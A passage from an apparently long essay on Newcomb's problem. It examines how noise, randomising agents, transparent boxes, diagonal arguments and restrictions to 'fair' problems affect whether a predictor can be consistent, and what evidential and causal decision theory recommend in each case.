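A small increase in p raises g at a rate of 6p(1 − p) and reduces the expected income from the visible box at a rate of $1,000. The expected payoff is highest where the two effects balance:

$1,000,000 × 6p(1 − p) = $1,000

So p(1 − p) = 1/6,000. The payoff is highest at p = 0.999833, or about 1 − 1/6,000, where it is eight cents more than the payoff from one-boxing every time.

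The agent gains because one simulation that two-boxes can't change the majority. An agent that two-boxes once in 6,000 games collects an average of about 17 cents per game from the visible box. It loses the million only when at least two simulations two-box, which happens about once in 12 million games, for an average loss of about 8 cents per game.

The same calculation for other numbers of simulations shows how the majority rule connects the proportional and threshold rules:

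| Independent simulations | Best p | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 3 | 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 |
| 11 | 0.946 | $1,000,045 |
| 101 | 0.703 | $1,000,287 |

A predictor that runs one simulation follows the proportional rule. If it runs a very large number and predicts whichever choice the majority make, its prediction almost always matches the agent's likelier choice, so the best p approaches 1/2 and the payoff approaches $1,000,500. An agent that knows only that the predictor "simulates" it therefore can't work out how much money it would gain by randomising.

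Neal also asks whether randomising would make sense to the participants themselves. He assumes that the simulated participants are conscious, can't tell that they are simulations and want the real person to do well. Since there are three simulations and one real person, each participant has a probability of 1/4 of being real. One-boxing costs a real participant $1,000. A simulated participant's choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and one-boxing then gains the real person $1,000,000. The advantage of one-boxing is therefore:

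−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

This is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, the same condition as before. Participants would prefer to two-box if p were slightly higher and to one-box if it were slightly lower, so the solution is stable. EDT and CDT agree on these values because a participant's beliefs about the others depend on the p she has adopted, not on how her own randomising turns out. Neal concludes that it is a mistake to treat a person and her simulations as a single person who must always make the same choice.

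He analyses only deliberate randomising and sets aside simulations that differ because, for example, one was distracted at a crucial point. His calculation from the outside observer's position still applies to a noisy program, because it uses only p and the independence of the runs. Removing all the noise from such a program would reduce its expected payoff by eight cents. But the noise must be independent across the simulations. If the predictor generated one flicker value and used it in all three, the simulations would always agree and the best p would again be 1.

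### Nozick's clause

Nozick's clause makes deliberate randomising unprofitable, because an agent that randomises finds the opaque box empty and can expect no more than $1,000.

Nozick worded the clause in two ways. In 1969 he applied it to people who consciously randomise, for example by tossing a coin, or by deciding to perform one act if the next object they happen to see is blue and the other act if it isn't. His 1974 restatement in Gardner's column is broader. It omits "consciously" and applies whenever the predictor expects you to "base your choice on some random event", although basing a choice on something still suggests a decision to do so.

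The blue-object example is very close to the light-sensing robot. Both agents choose according to something they see that has nothing to do with the boxes. But the person adopted her rule in order to randomise. The robot has a rule about brightness, and the flicker affects its choice because its sensor is imperfect. The clause as worded in 1969 doesn't cover the robot, so the predictor still needs some other rule for it.

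Extending the clause to all noise would supply a rule, but a very harsh one. Any physical device can malfunction. If a program meant to one-box has a one-in-a-billion chance of two-boxing by accident, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the program's expected payoff falls from about $1,000,000 to a ten-thousandth of a cent. If no agent can remove its noise completely, every agent finds the box empty and should two-box. The problem is then consistent and its payoffs are fixed, but EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing.

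Tolerating small amounts of noise doesn't solve this. Suppose the predictor ignores noise that makes the agent two-box at most once in 100 times. That is a threshold rule with the threshold at 0.99 instead of 1/2, so the best p is 0.99, with an expected payoff of $1,000,010. Agents without noise would have a reason to add some, and the clause would no longer stop people from profiting by randomising.

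To penalise only deliberate randomising, the predictor has to consider the source of the variation as well as its size. Suppose a second robot has a perfect sensor and a program that draws a whole number from 1 to 10 and two-boxes on a 10. Both robots have p = 0.9. The predictor could leave the box empty for the second robot, because its programmer chose to randomise, and treat the first one differently. The payoff would then depend on the program's history as well as on how often it makes each choice.

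Even the history may not be enough to tell whether the noise counts as unavoidable, because that depends on which programs the agent could have had. The first robot's programmer did not want flicker to affect the choice, but could have written a program that ignores the sensor and always one-boxes. The line is clearer in some cases involving people. Neal mentions someone whose choice depends on whether a particular memory happens to surface, or whether her pencil lead breaks during a calculation. Nobody would say she had randomised, but a predictor might be able to give only a probability for her choice.

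### Objections to the clause

Neal calls a ban on randomising unmotivated and compares it to a rule that the box stays empty if the participant's reasoning involves logarithms. He thinks it odd to forbid randomising here because it is a common strategy in games. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because tossing a coin, unlike using logarithms, makes a person harder to predict. But the ban still penalises a way of choosing, although the problem was meant to test which choice is rational.

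Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an online reference article, objects that Nozick's clause, which it credits to Newcomb himself, violates "algorithm-independence". This presumably means that an agent's payoff should depend on what it chooses, not how it reaches the choice. The requirement is reasonable when the predictor can foresee every choice and fill the box accordingly, but a predictor that knows nothing about the noise can't do this. Suppose one program has p = 0.9, another has p = 0.1, and both happen to one-box today. Such a predictor could treat them alike only by ignoring the difference between their programs. Replacing Nozick's clause with the proportional or threshold rule therefore doesn't restore algorithm-independence.

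Arbital suggests supposing that the predictor can foresee coin tosses, which makes its predictions accurate even for an agent that chooses at random. An agent that one-boxes with probability p then gets $1,000,000 whenever it one-boxes and $1,000 whenever it two-boxes, so its expected payoff is $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p).

This is Aaronson's formula, but the two predictors are different. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to decide. Against the predictor that foresees the toss, it leaves with either $1,000,000 or $1,000. Against Aaronson's predictor, it is equally likely to leave with $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 or nothing. The average is $500,500 in both cases. However, D is 1 for the predictor that foresees the toss and 0 for Aaronson's, so once the agent has committed to the coin, EDT still favours one-boxing only against the first. The average payoff for each p therefore doesn't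 determine which act EDT recommends.

Other writers also assume that the predictor can foresee random choices. Leslie (1991) describes someone who has faced the boxes 20,000 times, often choosing as randomly as he could. He always finds a message in the opaque box from a "Professor Laplace", who claims to have predicted his choice. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) expresses the problem in a formal language for probabilistic processes and adds a constraint that the prediction matches the action. This constraint is also consistent for a noisy agent, but only if the predictor has information about the noise. The constraint doesn't explain where that information comes from.

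### Randomness that a simulation can reproduce

Some choices seem random only to the person making them. Neal describes someone who one-boxes if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She probably doesn't know the answer until she works it out, but a predictor with her phone number could work it out first. Aaronson imagines a person who thinks of an old summer camp, a counsellor and a hidden candy bar, counts 27 letters in the words that come to mind, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Aaronson argues that a choice can depend on any of a person's memories, so a reliable predictor would have to simulate the whole person. A simulation that detailed would also count 27 letters.

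In the notation f(s, n), these choices contain no noise hidden from the predictor. The phone number and the memories already exist when the predictor examines the agent, so it can copy them. Similarly, if a program calculates its "random" numbers from a stored starting value, a predictor that copies both the program and the value will get the same numbers. However, it cannot copy numbers that a physical process, such as radioactive decay, produces after the prediction.

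Nozick's 1969 clause instead applies to agents who consciously randomise. The person who adds up her phone number is doing this, so under the clause the predictor leaves her box empty, even though a good predictor would forecast her choice correctly. The robot isn't consciously randomising, so the clause doesn't apply to it, even though its choice is unpredictable. If the clause was meant to deal with agents whose choices the predictor can't foresee, it covers some agents it didn't need to and misses others that it should cover. A version based on what the predictor can find out would fit that purpose better, but it would bring back the difficulty about noise that no agent can remove.

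Neal says that a predictor can easily predict a digital agent perfectly by copying its exact state and running the copy on a faster computer, provided that the agent's surroundings are also artificial. He gives video from the outside world as an example of an input that would break this condition. The robot's light sensor also breaks it, even if the predictor copies the robot's program exactly.

George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas who read Gardner's column, had a similar worry about people. He argued that the predictor couldn't know about every light signal that would reach a person's eyes before the choice, because that information would have to travel faster than light. This is a good reason to think that a predictor can't foresee all of an agent's input, but it may still be able to foresee the choice, since many people would choose the same way whatever they saw.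 Even when the input affects the choice, the predictor may still know the probability of each choice, which is all that the proportional and threshold rules require.

Those rules require the agent's choice to have probabilities that can be known. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson 2013) separates "merely probabilistic" unpredictability, like that of a radioactive atom, from "Knightian" unpredictability, which nobody can reliably describe even with probabilities. Aaronson thinks it is an open scientific question whether human brains are unpredictable in the Knightian sense. He gives ordinary computers with random-number generators as an example of machines that are not. A program of that kind has a definite p that the predictor can use, and so does the robot as long as its flicker follows known odds. If the flicker had no known odds, the predictor couldn't apply the proportional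 or threshold rule. It could still run three simulations with made-up readings, but the majority would depend on how it made them up.

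## Agents that can see or compute the prediction

The agents considered so far choose without knowing the forecast. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent sees what is in the box before choosing. The box is full if the predictor forecast one-boxing and empty if it forecast two-boxing, so the agent can do the opposite of the forecast.

### Four policies for transparent boxes

Suppose the predictor tries to forecast the choice the agent will actually make. An agent without noise has four possible policies, because it can one-box or two-box when it sees a full box and can do either when it sees an empty one.

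| Policy | If the predictor forecasts one-boxing (box full) | If the predictor forecasts two-boxing (box empty) | Number of correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One-boxes, $1,000,000, forecast right | One-boxes, $0, forecast wrong | 1 |
| Always two-box | Two-boxes, $1,001,000, forecast wrong | Two-boxes, $1,000, forecast right | 1 |
| One-box only if full | One-boxes, $1,000,000, forecast right | Two-boxes, $1,000, forecast right | 2 |
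| One-box only if empty | Two-boxes, $1,001,000, forecast wrong | One-boxes, $0, forecast wrong | 0 |

If the predictor is never wrong, an agent that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000 and an agent that always two-boxes gets $1,000. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full makes either prediction come true, so the predictor's accuracy alone doesn't determine the agent's payoff. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that a powerful predictor can control an agent by choosing which consistent possibility occurs. To save money, a predictor could leave the box empty for this agent every time and still have a perfect record.

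The contrary policy is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. A predictor that fills the box exactly when it forecasts one-boxing is always wrong about an agent with this policy, because the agent does the opposite of either forecast. The problem's conditions therefore contradict each other for such an agent.

Requiring less accuracy from the predictor does not solve the problem. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, consider a purely statistical claim: the box is full in 99% of cases where the agent one-boxes and empty in 99% of cases where it two-boxes. The contrary policy, which one-boxes when the box is empty and two-boxes when it is full, makes this claim false too, because both figures are then zero. They draw decision problems as graphs whose arrows show which variables depend on which. These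 graphs may not contain loops, but here the forecast and the choice depend on each other. Some writers ban the contrary policy for this reason, while MacDermott and colleagues have the predictor forecast the agent's response to one particular observation.

The predictor may know the contrary agent's program perfectly and fail only because its rule for filling the box reveals the forecast to the agent, which then does the opposite. If the predictor instead filled the box at random and sealed its forecast in an envelope, it could be right every time by forecasting two-boxing when the box was full and one-boxing when it was empty.

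The contrary policy is worth considering even though nobody would want to follow it in Newcomb's problem, where an agent that one-boxes on seeing an empty box leaves $1,000 behind and gets nothing. With other payoffs, the policy can be sensible. *Newcomb's Paradox*, an online essay, describes two transparent boxes, P and Q, and a predictor that puts money in whichever box it expects the player to leave. The predictor is right only if the player takes the empty box, so a player who takes the money makes every forecast wrong.

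### An agent that misreads the box

Suppose a contrary agent looks at the box through a camera that reports the wrong contents with probability e, whatever the contents are. The agent one-boxes with probability e if the box is full and 1 − e if it is empty, and otherwise two-boxes. Each choice now has a definite probability given the contents, but whichever forecast the predictor makes is right only with probability e.

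| Policy | Chance that a forecast of one-boxing is right | Chance that a forecast of two-boxing is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 1 | 0 |
| Always two-box | 0 | 1 |
| One-box only if the camera reports "full" | 1 − e | 1 − e |
| One-box only if the camera reports "empty" | e | e |

With a camera that is wrong once in 100 times, the predictor is right about the contrary agent once in 100 times. It can't improve on this by foreseeing the camera's errors, because either forecast would be right on a run with an error and neither would be right on a run without one. With the light sensor, by contrast, the peeking predictor did improve its accuracy by foreseeing errors.

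For both conditional accuracies to be 0.99, e would also have to be 0.99. A camera like that nearly always shows the opposite of what is there, so the agent would in effect one-box only if the box is full.

Even if the predictor doesn't have to be accurate, the payoff is still undetermined. With e at 0.01, the contrary agent's expected payoff is $1,000,990 if the predictor fills the box and $10 if it doesn't. Both forecasts are equally inaccurate, so a predictor that aims only to be right has no reason to prefer either. The noise removes the contradiction, but the problem is still ill posed for this agent until it specifies which forecast the predictor makes.

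### What a little noise does for EDT

Noise also solves a technical problem for EDT. To evaluate two-boxing after seeing a full box, EDT needs the expected payoff conditional on the box being full and the agent two-boxing. If the predictor is never wrong, these two events never happen together, so the calculation requires dividing by zero and the value of two-boxing is undefined.

This difficulty disappears if the predictor has any chance of being wrong. For example, suppose an agent assigns probability 0.5 to always one-boxing and 0.5 to always two-boxing, and the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. The probability that the box is full and the agent two-boxes is then 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Given a full box, EDT assigns a value of $1,000,000 to one-boxing and $1,001,000 to two-boxing, so it recommends two-boxing.

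EDT's recommendation depends on where the noise is. Suppose instead that the predictor is perfect, the agent's camera is wrong 1% of the time, and the camera reports a full box. If the agent one-boxes, it is an agent that always one-boxes, so the box is full. If it two-boxes, the predictor must have left the box empty, and the camera is wrong. EDT now values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000.

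If the predictor and the camera are each wrong 1% of the time, and the agent two-boxes after the camera reports a full box, then one of them has erred, and it is equally likely to be either. Two-boxing therefore has an expected payoff of $501,000, compared with about $999,900 for one-boxing. EDT recommends two-boxing only if the camera's errors are roughly a thousand times rarer than the predictor's. MacDermott and colleagues say that EDT two-boxes in the transparent problem because the agent already knows what is in the box. That is correct for an agent with perfect sight, but a small amount of observation noise can lead EDT to recommend one-boxing instead.

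None of this makes the predictor more accurate about a contrary agent. *Embedded Agency* discusses epsilon-exploration, in which an agent acts at random a small fraction of the time so that it stays uncertain about its own choices. If a contrary agent with perfect sight acts at random 2% of the time, the forecast is right in half of those cases and wrong whenever the agent doesn't act at random. EDT can calculate the value of every act, but the predictor is still wrong 99% of the time.

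### Computing the forecast behind an opaque box

An agent may be able to work out what is in an opaque box without seeing inside. Neal allows participants to know something about the predictor's method, but not the prediction itself. If the agent and the predictor are both programs, knowing the method can be enough to find the prediction, because an agent that has the predictor's code and inputs can run a copy and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

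In *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, Cavalcanti discusses a story that Schlesinger told in 1974, in which a well-wisher who can see inside the opaque box advises the agent. The well-wisher would always advise taking both boxes, so the advice doesn't reveal what the box contains. Cavalcanti concludes that, in general, other people may have the information behind the prediction but the agent must not, because an agent who had it could falsify the prediction.

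In *Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states*, Slimepriestess (2022) proposes that an agent that forecasts the predictor should one-box if it expects the opaque box to be empty. The predictor should therefore forecast one-boxing and fill the box, which lets the agent take both. A commenter replied that this misunderstands the original set-up. The reply seems right for the ordinary problem, because the predictor fills the box only once and the agent can't refill it by changing its plan later. But an agent that could run the predictor's code could read the forecast and do the opposite, without needing to refill the box.

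If the agent computes the prediction by running the predictor, and the predictor works by running a copy of the agent, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes. The predictor therefore makes no forecast.

A correct forecast can exist even if simulating the agent would never end. The equation x = x/2 + 1 has the solution x = 2, but someone who kept substituting the right-hand side for x would never finish. *Newcomb's Paradox* sets up a similar equation for an ideal agent that takes whichever act pays more, with the forecast held fixed. Such an agent two-boxes under either forecast, so only a forecast of two-boxing is right. A predictor could find this solution by the same argument, without simulating anything. The essay denies that this makes two-boxing the best choice, because the equations only give the conditions that must hold for the predictor to exist. The equation has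 no solution for an agent that does the opposite of the forecast. The essay concludes that such a predictor requires some limit on either the agent's knowledge or its choice.

The predictor could also use noise of its own. Suppose it forecasts one-boxing with probability g, using a random event that the agent can't copy. The agent has to use a separate random event in its simulation, and then does the opposite of what the simulation forecasts. The real forecast is right only when it differs from the simulated one, which has probability 2g(1 − g). The noise removes the contradiction, but this probability is never more than 1/2, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss. D is also zero, because the agent's choice is independent of the real forecast.

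### What diagonalisation proves

A short proof, known as a diagonal argument, shows that no program that always stops can correctly predict every program's choice. Suppose a program P can read the code of any other program, always stops, and outputs "one-box" or "two-box". Another program, C, can then run P on C's own code and make the opposite choice. C can do this because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own code. Since P always stops, C also stops and makes a choice, and P's prediction of that choice is wrong.

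This proves that every predictor is wrong about some program, but not that some program defeats every predictor. C makes one definite choice, so either the predictor that always outputs "one-box" or the one that always outputs "two-box" is right about it. A more useful predictor could run C until it stops and report the result. Newcomb's problem needs only one predictor that is right about one agent. The proof rules this out only if the agent runs that predictor and does the opposite.

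A more troublesome agent receives the code of whichever predictor it faces, runs it and does the opposite of the prediction. Any predictor that this agent can run to the end will be wrong about it. But the agent needs the predictor's complete code, all its inputs and enough time to run it, and it has none of these in the ordinary problem.

*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) connects predicting choices with the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. The paper uses an agent that falsifies predictions about itself to argue that no algorithm can predict every agent's choice. It adds that an agent's behaviour may therefore look random without being random. This unpredictability differs from input noise because the agent's choice can follow completely from its program and situation.

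The halting problem, as an objection to Newcomb's problem, has the same limitation as the diagonal argument, because it concerns all programs. It also depends on programs that may run forever, so it does not arise for an agent that is certain to choose within an hour.

### Whether anyone can understand the problem

In *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, Maitzen and Wilson (2003) make the much broader argument that nobody can understand the problem, whatever agent it concerns and however accurate the predictor is.

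Maitzen and Wilson start with an agent who faces the boxes but doesn't believe that their contents depend on a prediction. She should obviously take both, so this isn't Newcomb's problem. To face Newcomb's problem, she has to believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take. They then ask in which circumstances she will take that number, and the answer is those in which she believes that the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take. This answer also ends with "how many boxes she will take", so they can ask the same question again, and so on forever.

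They think the regress can stop only if "how many boxes you will take" simply means "two boxes". The agent then believes that the predictor forecast two-boxing and left the opaque box empty, so she should obviously take both. The problem is therefore either trivial or impossible to describe in finitely many words, and no human can understand an infinitely long description. They think the one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate with or betray the other, has a similar defect.

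We can identify an event by its time and place, as when we speak of the number of boxes that Anna takes in this room at noon. A description of the forecast therefore doesn't have to include everything she believes when she chooses, as the argument assumes it must. Anna can believe that the predictor has forecast this number without believing that it forecast two, in the same way that someone can believe that a sealed envelope contains the winner's name without believing that it contains the name Smith. Maitzen and Wilson dismiss replies that merely repeat the short description, but this reply gives a reason why nobody has to expand it.

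The case of a program is even clearer, because an engineer can write down its code and its input, both of which are finite. The input may include the statement that a predictor has forecast what this program will do with this input. If there is no noise and the program stops, its choice is also definite.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, a regress can count against a theory by revealing some other fault in it or by being objectionable in itself. Maitzen and Wilson's regress would reveal a serious fault if a reader had to understand all the longer descriptions before the short one. Many regresses don't require this. If it is true that snow is white, then it is true that it is true that snow is white, and so on, but nobody has to work through the series to understand the original sentence.

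Maitzen and Wilson also consider a version of the problem that leaves out the predictor and states only the conditional probabilities. They reply that a probability conditional on one-boxing is undefined if one-boxing has probability zero. A rational agent gives one-boxing probability zero unless she already accepts that the million is likely if she one-boxes. She can't accept this until the conditional probability is defined, which requires her to give one-boxing a probability above zero.

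This reasoning is circular but not contradictory. An agent can give one-boxing a probability of 0.5 and think that the million is 90% likely if she one-boxes, and these beliefs support each other. Input noise removes the circularity, because the robot in the darker room one-boxes nine times in ten whatever it believes about the value of doing so. An engineer could measure both of the peeking predictor's conditional accuracies from past runs before considering what the robot should do.

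### The comparison with the Liar paradox

Maitzen and Wilson compare Newcomb's problem to the Liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which on one view seems meaningful but isn't. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, replies that the Liar is paradoxical precisely because it is meaningful. He thinks the circularity in Newcomb's problem is also perfectly intelligible, but that it leads to a contradiction. His derivation has two premises:

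- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Together, the premises imply that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose. The contradiction remains even though Slezak's demon is right only 95% of the time, because someone who always does the opposite of what it predicts makes it wrong every time. The premise that the agent follows this policy is the weak one. An agent who can neither see nor compute the prediction has no way to follow it, because even if she wants to outwit the demon, she can only guess what it predicted.

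Slezak also suggests how to stage the problem in a laboratory. Electrodes on a person's scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before she is conscious of making a decision. A computer could use this signal to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. If this experiment would present the same problem, as Slezak says, then the problem's conditions can all be met at once. Neal calls it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between the prediction and the choice, because the participant needs time to deliberate. That would also be too little time for her to work out the prediction and reverse her choice.

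*Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (2006) groups Slezak, Maitzen and Wilson with Roy Sorensen and Graham Priest as holders of a "no box" view, the view that it is a mistake to think there is a right choice. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, tries to defend the problem's legitimacy against several of them. Slezak had criticised Burgess's earlier suggestion that a brain state at the time of a scan causes both the prediction and the later decision. Slezak says that the only relevant brain state is the one at the moment of decision, which the predictor can't use without backward causation. A program without noise is a counterexample, because its state at the time of the scan already determines its decision. If noise enters after the scan, there is a gap between the scanned state and the state at the moment of decision, as Slezak says.

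### Coelho's four assumptions

Coelho (2026), in *Newcomb's problem is incoherent*, finds a contradiction in what the agent is supposed to know. He argues that these four assumptions can't all be true:

1. The agent knows that the prediction matches its choice.
2. The agent knows that it will do whatever it thinks best.
3. The agent knows which choice it thinks best.
4. The agent does not know what the prediction is.

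Suppose the agent concludes that one-boxing is best. It then knows that it will one-box, so it knows that the predictor forecast one-boxing, which contradicts assumption 4. It also knows that the opaque box is full, which seems to make two-boxing best after all. If it instead concludes that two-boxing is best, it can infer that the box is empty. This doesn't change its opinion about the best choice, but it still knows the prediction. Coelho accepts that giving up any one assumption produces a coherent situation, but thinks none of these situations is truly Newcomb's problem.

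The assumptions conflict, but Newcomb's problem probably doesn't need all of them at once. An agent usually learns which choice it thinks best by deliberating, so assumption 3 is false until it has finished. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* points out that a system may know its own algorithm and inputs exactly and still have to run the computation to find out what it will decide. Levi, quoted by Slezak, similarly argues that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that an agent can't coherently assign probabilities to what it will do while it is still deliberating.

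Coelho could find some support in Bermúdez, whom he discusses in an earlier post, *against newcomb* (2025). Bermúdez argues that the agent must know its own probabilities and utilities, and know that it maximises expected utility, because otherwise it couldn't see that EDT and CDT conflict. An agent with this knowledge has what it needs to work out its choice. But it may not have done so yet, which is normal in any decision that requires thought.

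The step from "the box is full" back to two-boxing also depends on which decision theory is right. An agent that infers a full box from its own intention to one-box would lose that evidence if it two-boxed. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, EDT therefore still recommends one-boxing, as long as the agent gives two-boxing some probability. CDT recommends two-boxing, but this disagreement is not enough by itself to show that the problem is incoherent. In the transparent problem, the agent instead gets its evidence by looking at the box, so the evidence does not depend on its intention.

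*Two-boxing is irrational* considers an agent who already thinks he will two-box, and argues that he has no intelligible aim that would justify two-boxing over one-boxing. Whether or not the argument is right, it treats what he should do as a meaningful question even after he has formed a belief about his choice. Coelho's 2026 post gives no argument that such a case falls outside Newcomb's problem.

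Noise can make assumption 2 false without making the problem trivial. Suppose the robot concludes that one-boxing is best, but a random fault in its arm makes it two-box one time in ten. The robot then doesn't know which choice it will make. If the predictor can inspect the fault in advance and is always right, the robot knows that the prediction matches its choice but doesn't know what the prediction is. D is 1, so EDT and CDT still disagree.

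In his 2025 post, Coelho argues that an agent can't know that its choice will match the prediction unless it has evidence about which act it will perform. He allows that a mechanism might link the choice and the prediction, but thinks it would either leave the agent with nothing to decide or make such knowledge impossible. Two computers running the same program without noise seem to be a counterexample. An engineer who gives them the same input knows that their choices will match, even if she doesn't know what they will choose, and each program still has to deliberate to reach its choice. However, if each computer receives its own random input after she sets them up, she can no longer be certain that their choices will match.

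## Limiting the agents the predictor must predict

Most agents that make prediction impossible do so by learning the prediction and then defying it. A defender of Newcomb's problem can exclude those agents. On this defence, the problem doesn't need a predictor that is right about every possible program, only one that is reliable for some class of agents that includes the one choosing.

### Time limits

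In *Free agency and determinism* (2021), the physicist Seth Lloyd treats agents as programs that receive a description of a decision and either answer yes or no or run forever without answering. Adapting Turing's proof about the halting problem, he argues that no program can predict the answers of all such agents. If every agent has to answer within a fixed time, however, one program can predict them all by running each agent until the time is up and reporting its answer, if there is one. The rules of Newcomb's problem would then have to cover an agent that misses the deadline, perhaps by giving it nothing.

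A time limit also rules out an agent that runs the predictor and does the opposite, if the predictor has more time than the agent. Suppose agents must choose within an hour, and the predictor takes two hours to simulate an hour of an agent's computation. An agent that tried to run this predictor would run out of time before it got the forecast. As *Computational Theory of Biological Function I* points out, a program that calls a predictor as a subroutine and does the opposite of what it forecasts must be slightly bigger than the predictor and take slightly longer to run.

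No shortcut would let the defiant agent work out the forecast within the hour. If one did, the agent would do the opposite and still finish in time. The predictor would then be wrong about an agent it had simulated correctly from start to finish, which is impossible.

An agent with more computing power than the predictor could defy it, but doesn't have to. If the agent settles on one-boxing after a short calculation and leaves the rest of its hour unused, even a slow predictor can predict its choice. The class can therefore include powerful agents, as long as they reach their choice by a calculation short enough for the predictor to repeat.

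These limits don't help with transparent boxes, because the agent can read the forecast without computing anything. They don't help with noise either. The light-sensing robot chooses almost instantly, but a predictor that studied its program for a thousand years still couldn't foresee the flicker.

### Deterministic agents and visible noise

A predictor is guaranteed to be right about an agent only if the agent is deterministic or the predictor has access to its random bits. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) similarly assumes that either you have no coin in your pocket or the predictor can use a physical model to reliably predict how your coin will land.

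The first option requires f(s, n) to be the same for every value of n that could occur, and the second gives n to the predictor. Either option removes the blind predictor's difficulty.

The word "deterministic" doesn't always express this restriction. MacDermott and colleagues follow the convention in decision theory of considering only deterministic policies, and they note that a random policy can be modelled as a deterministic one if the agent observes a source of randomness before choosing. The robot is deterministic in this sense, because it always makes the same choice when it gets the same reading, but the blind predictor still can't see the reading. To make the agents predictable, the restriction must exclude any agent whose choice depends on something hidden from the predictor.

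### Banning policies that falsify the prediction

With transparent boxes, a deterministic agent that chooses quickly can still follow the contrary policy, so a further restriction bans any policy that makes the prediction false. Definitions from *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) help show what this ban removes. A comprehensive strategy is a function that maps every decision problem to one of its available acts. An agent that can bind itself has an extra act for each comprehensive strategy, with the same outcome as following that strategy would have had.

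An agent that could bind itself before the predictor fills the transparent boxes could choose any of the four policies. If it chose the contrary policy, no outcome would be possible if the predictor must be right. The ban restores consistency by removing that option, but the option remains physically possible, since a programmer could still write the contrary program and put it in front of the boxes.

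The ban still does not determine the payoff of an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full, since either prediction about it would be correct. One could add a tie-breaking rule or ban this policy too. Banning it would leave only agents that always one-box and agents that always two-box. Neal calls transparent versions of the problem "not entirely coherent" and notes that in them, unlike in the standard problem, the prediction has a causal effect on the choice. It has no such effect on the two remaining kinds of agent, because they ignore what they see.

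### Decision-determined problems

Yudkowsky restricts the problem instead of the agent. He calls a problem decision-determined if the payoff mechanism uses no facts about the agent except what sort of choice it makes in decisions it actually faces at some point in the problem. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the mechanism uses this information twice, at 7 a.m. when the predictor fills the box and at 8 a.m. when the agent takes one box or two.

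The mechanism may include chance, as long as all agents who make the same decision have the same probability of each payoff. For example, if the predictor fills the box with 90% probability for each agent that will one-box, two such agents may leave with different amounts even though they faced the same odds.

A record of past payoffs can't establish that payoffs depend only on the agent's choice. Yudkowsky imagines that everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. People with a certain gene would be ill for just a day after taking B, but by coincidence none of them has taken it. The record therefore suggests that the length of the illness depends only on the choice of vaccine, when it also depends on the gene. People who know they have the gene should choose B.

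The definition excludes a predictor that punishes one named algorithm. Suppose the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for program Q and fills it for every other program, whatever they choose:

| | Program Q | Any other program |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Every program should two-box here, but Q still ends up $1,000,000 poorer than the others. This difference is not evidence that Q chooses badly, because the payoff depends on which program performs the act as well as on the act itself. A table that lists payoffs only by act would therefore be incomplete. Yudkowsky excludes Nozick's original problem for a similar reason, since Nozick's clause makes the payoff depend on whether the agent tossed a coin.

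Defenders of CDT may want a narrower class of problems. Yudkowsky calls a problem action-determined if the mechanism uses only acts that the agent has already performed. No agent can outperform a CDT agent on these problems, but Newcomb's problem isn't one of them, because the predictor fills the box before the agent acts. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of CDT, held that such a predictor merely rewards irrationality.

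Yudkowsky replies with a case from Derek Parfit. A traveller stranded in a desert promises to pay a driver for a lift once they reach town. The driver can tell whether the traveller will keep the promise, and leaves him behind if he won't. The driver only wants to be paid and has no prejudice against any theory of rational choice, yet the traveller's fate depends on a decision he hasn't made. The case is a good reason not to dismiss every problem outside the action-determined class as artificial, but it doesn't show whether paying is rational once the driver has taken him to town.

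### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a similar restriction when they compare EDT and CDT with their own theory. They informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They would exclude a problem in which a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem but isn't facing it now.

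They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of an agent called Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on how a player acts, but Fiona always loses and other players may not. The game also seems to satisfy the wording of Yudkowsky's definition, because the copy's choice is a fixed part of the game and the only fact used about the player is her choice.

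The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz tests this notion of fairness with "Newcomb's Revenge", in which the demon rewards agents disposed to two-box. He thinks this looks completely analogous to the original, where the demon rewards agents disposed to one-box. The analogy holds if the disposition concerns the boxes the agent now faces. Both problems are then fair, but EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing in the second, since two-boxing goes with the million and also adds $1,000. If the demon instead rewards a disposition to two-box in the original problem, the reward depends on a decision the agent isn't facing, so the revenge version is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard.

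### Noise before and after the decision

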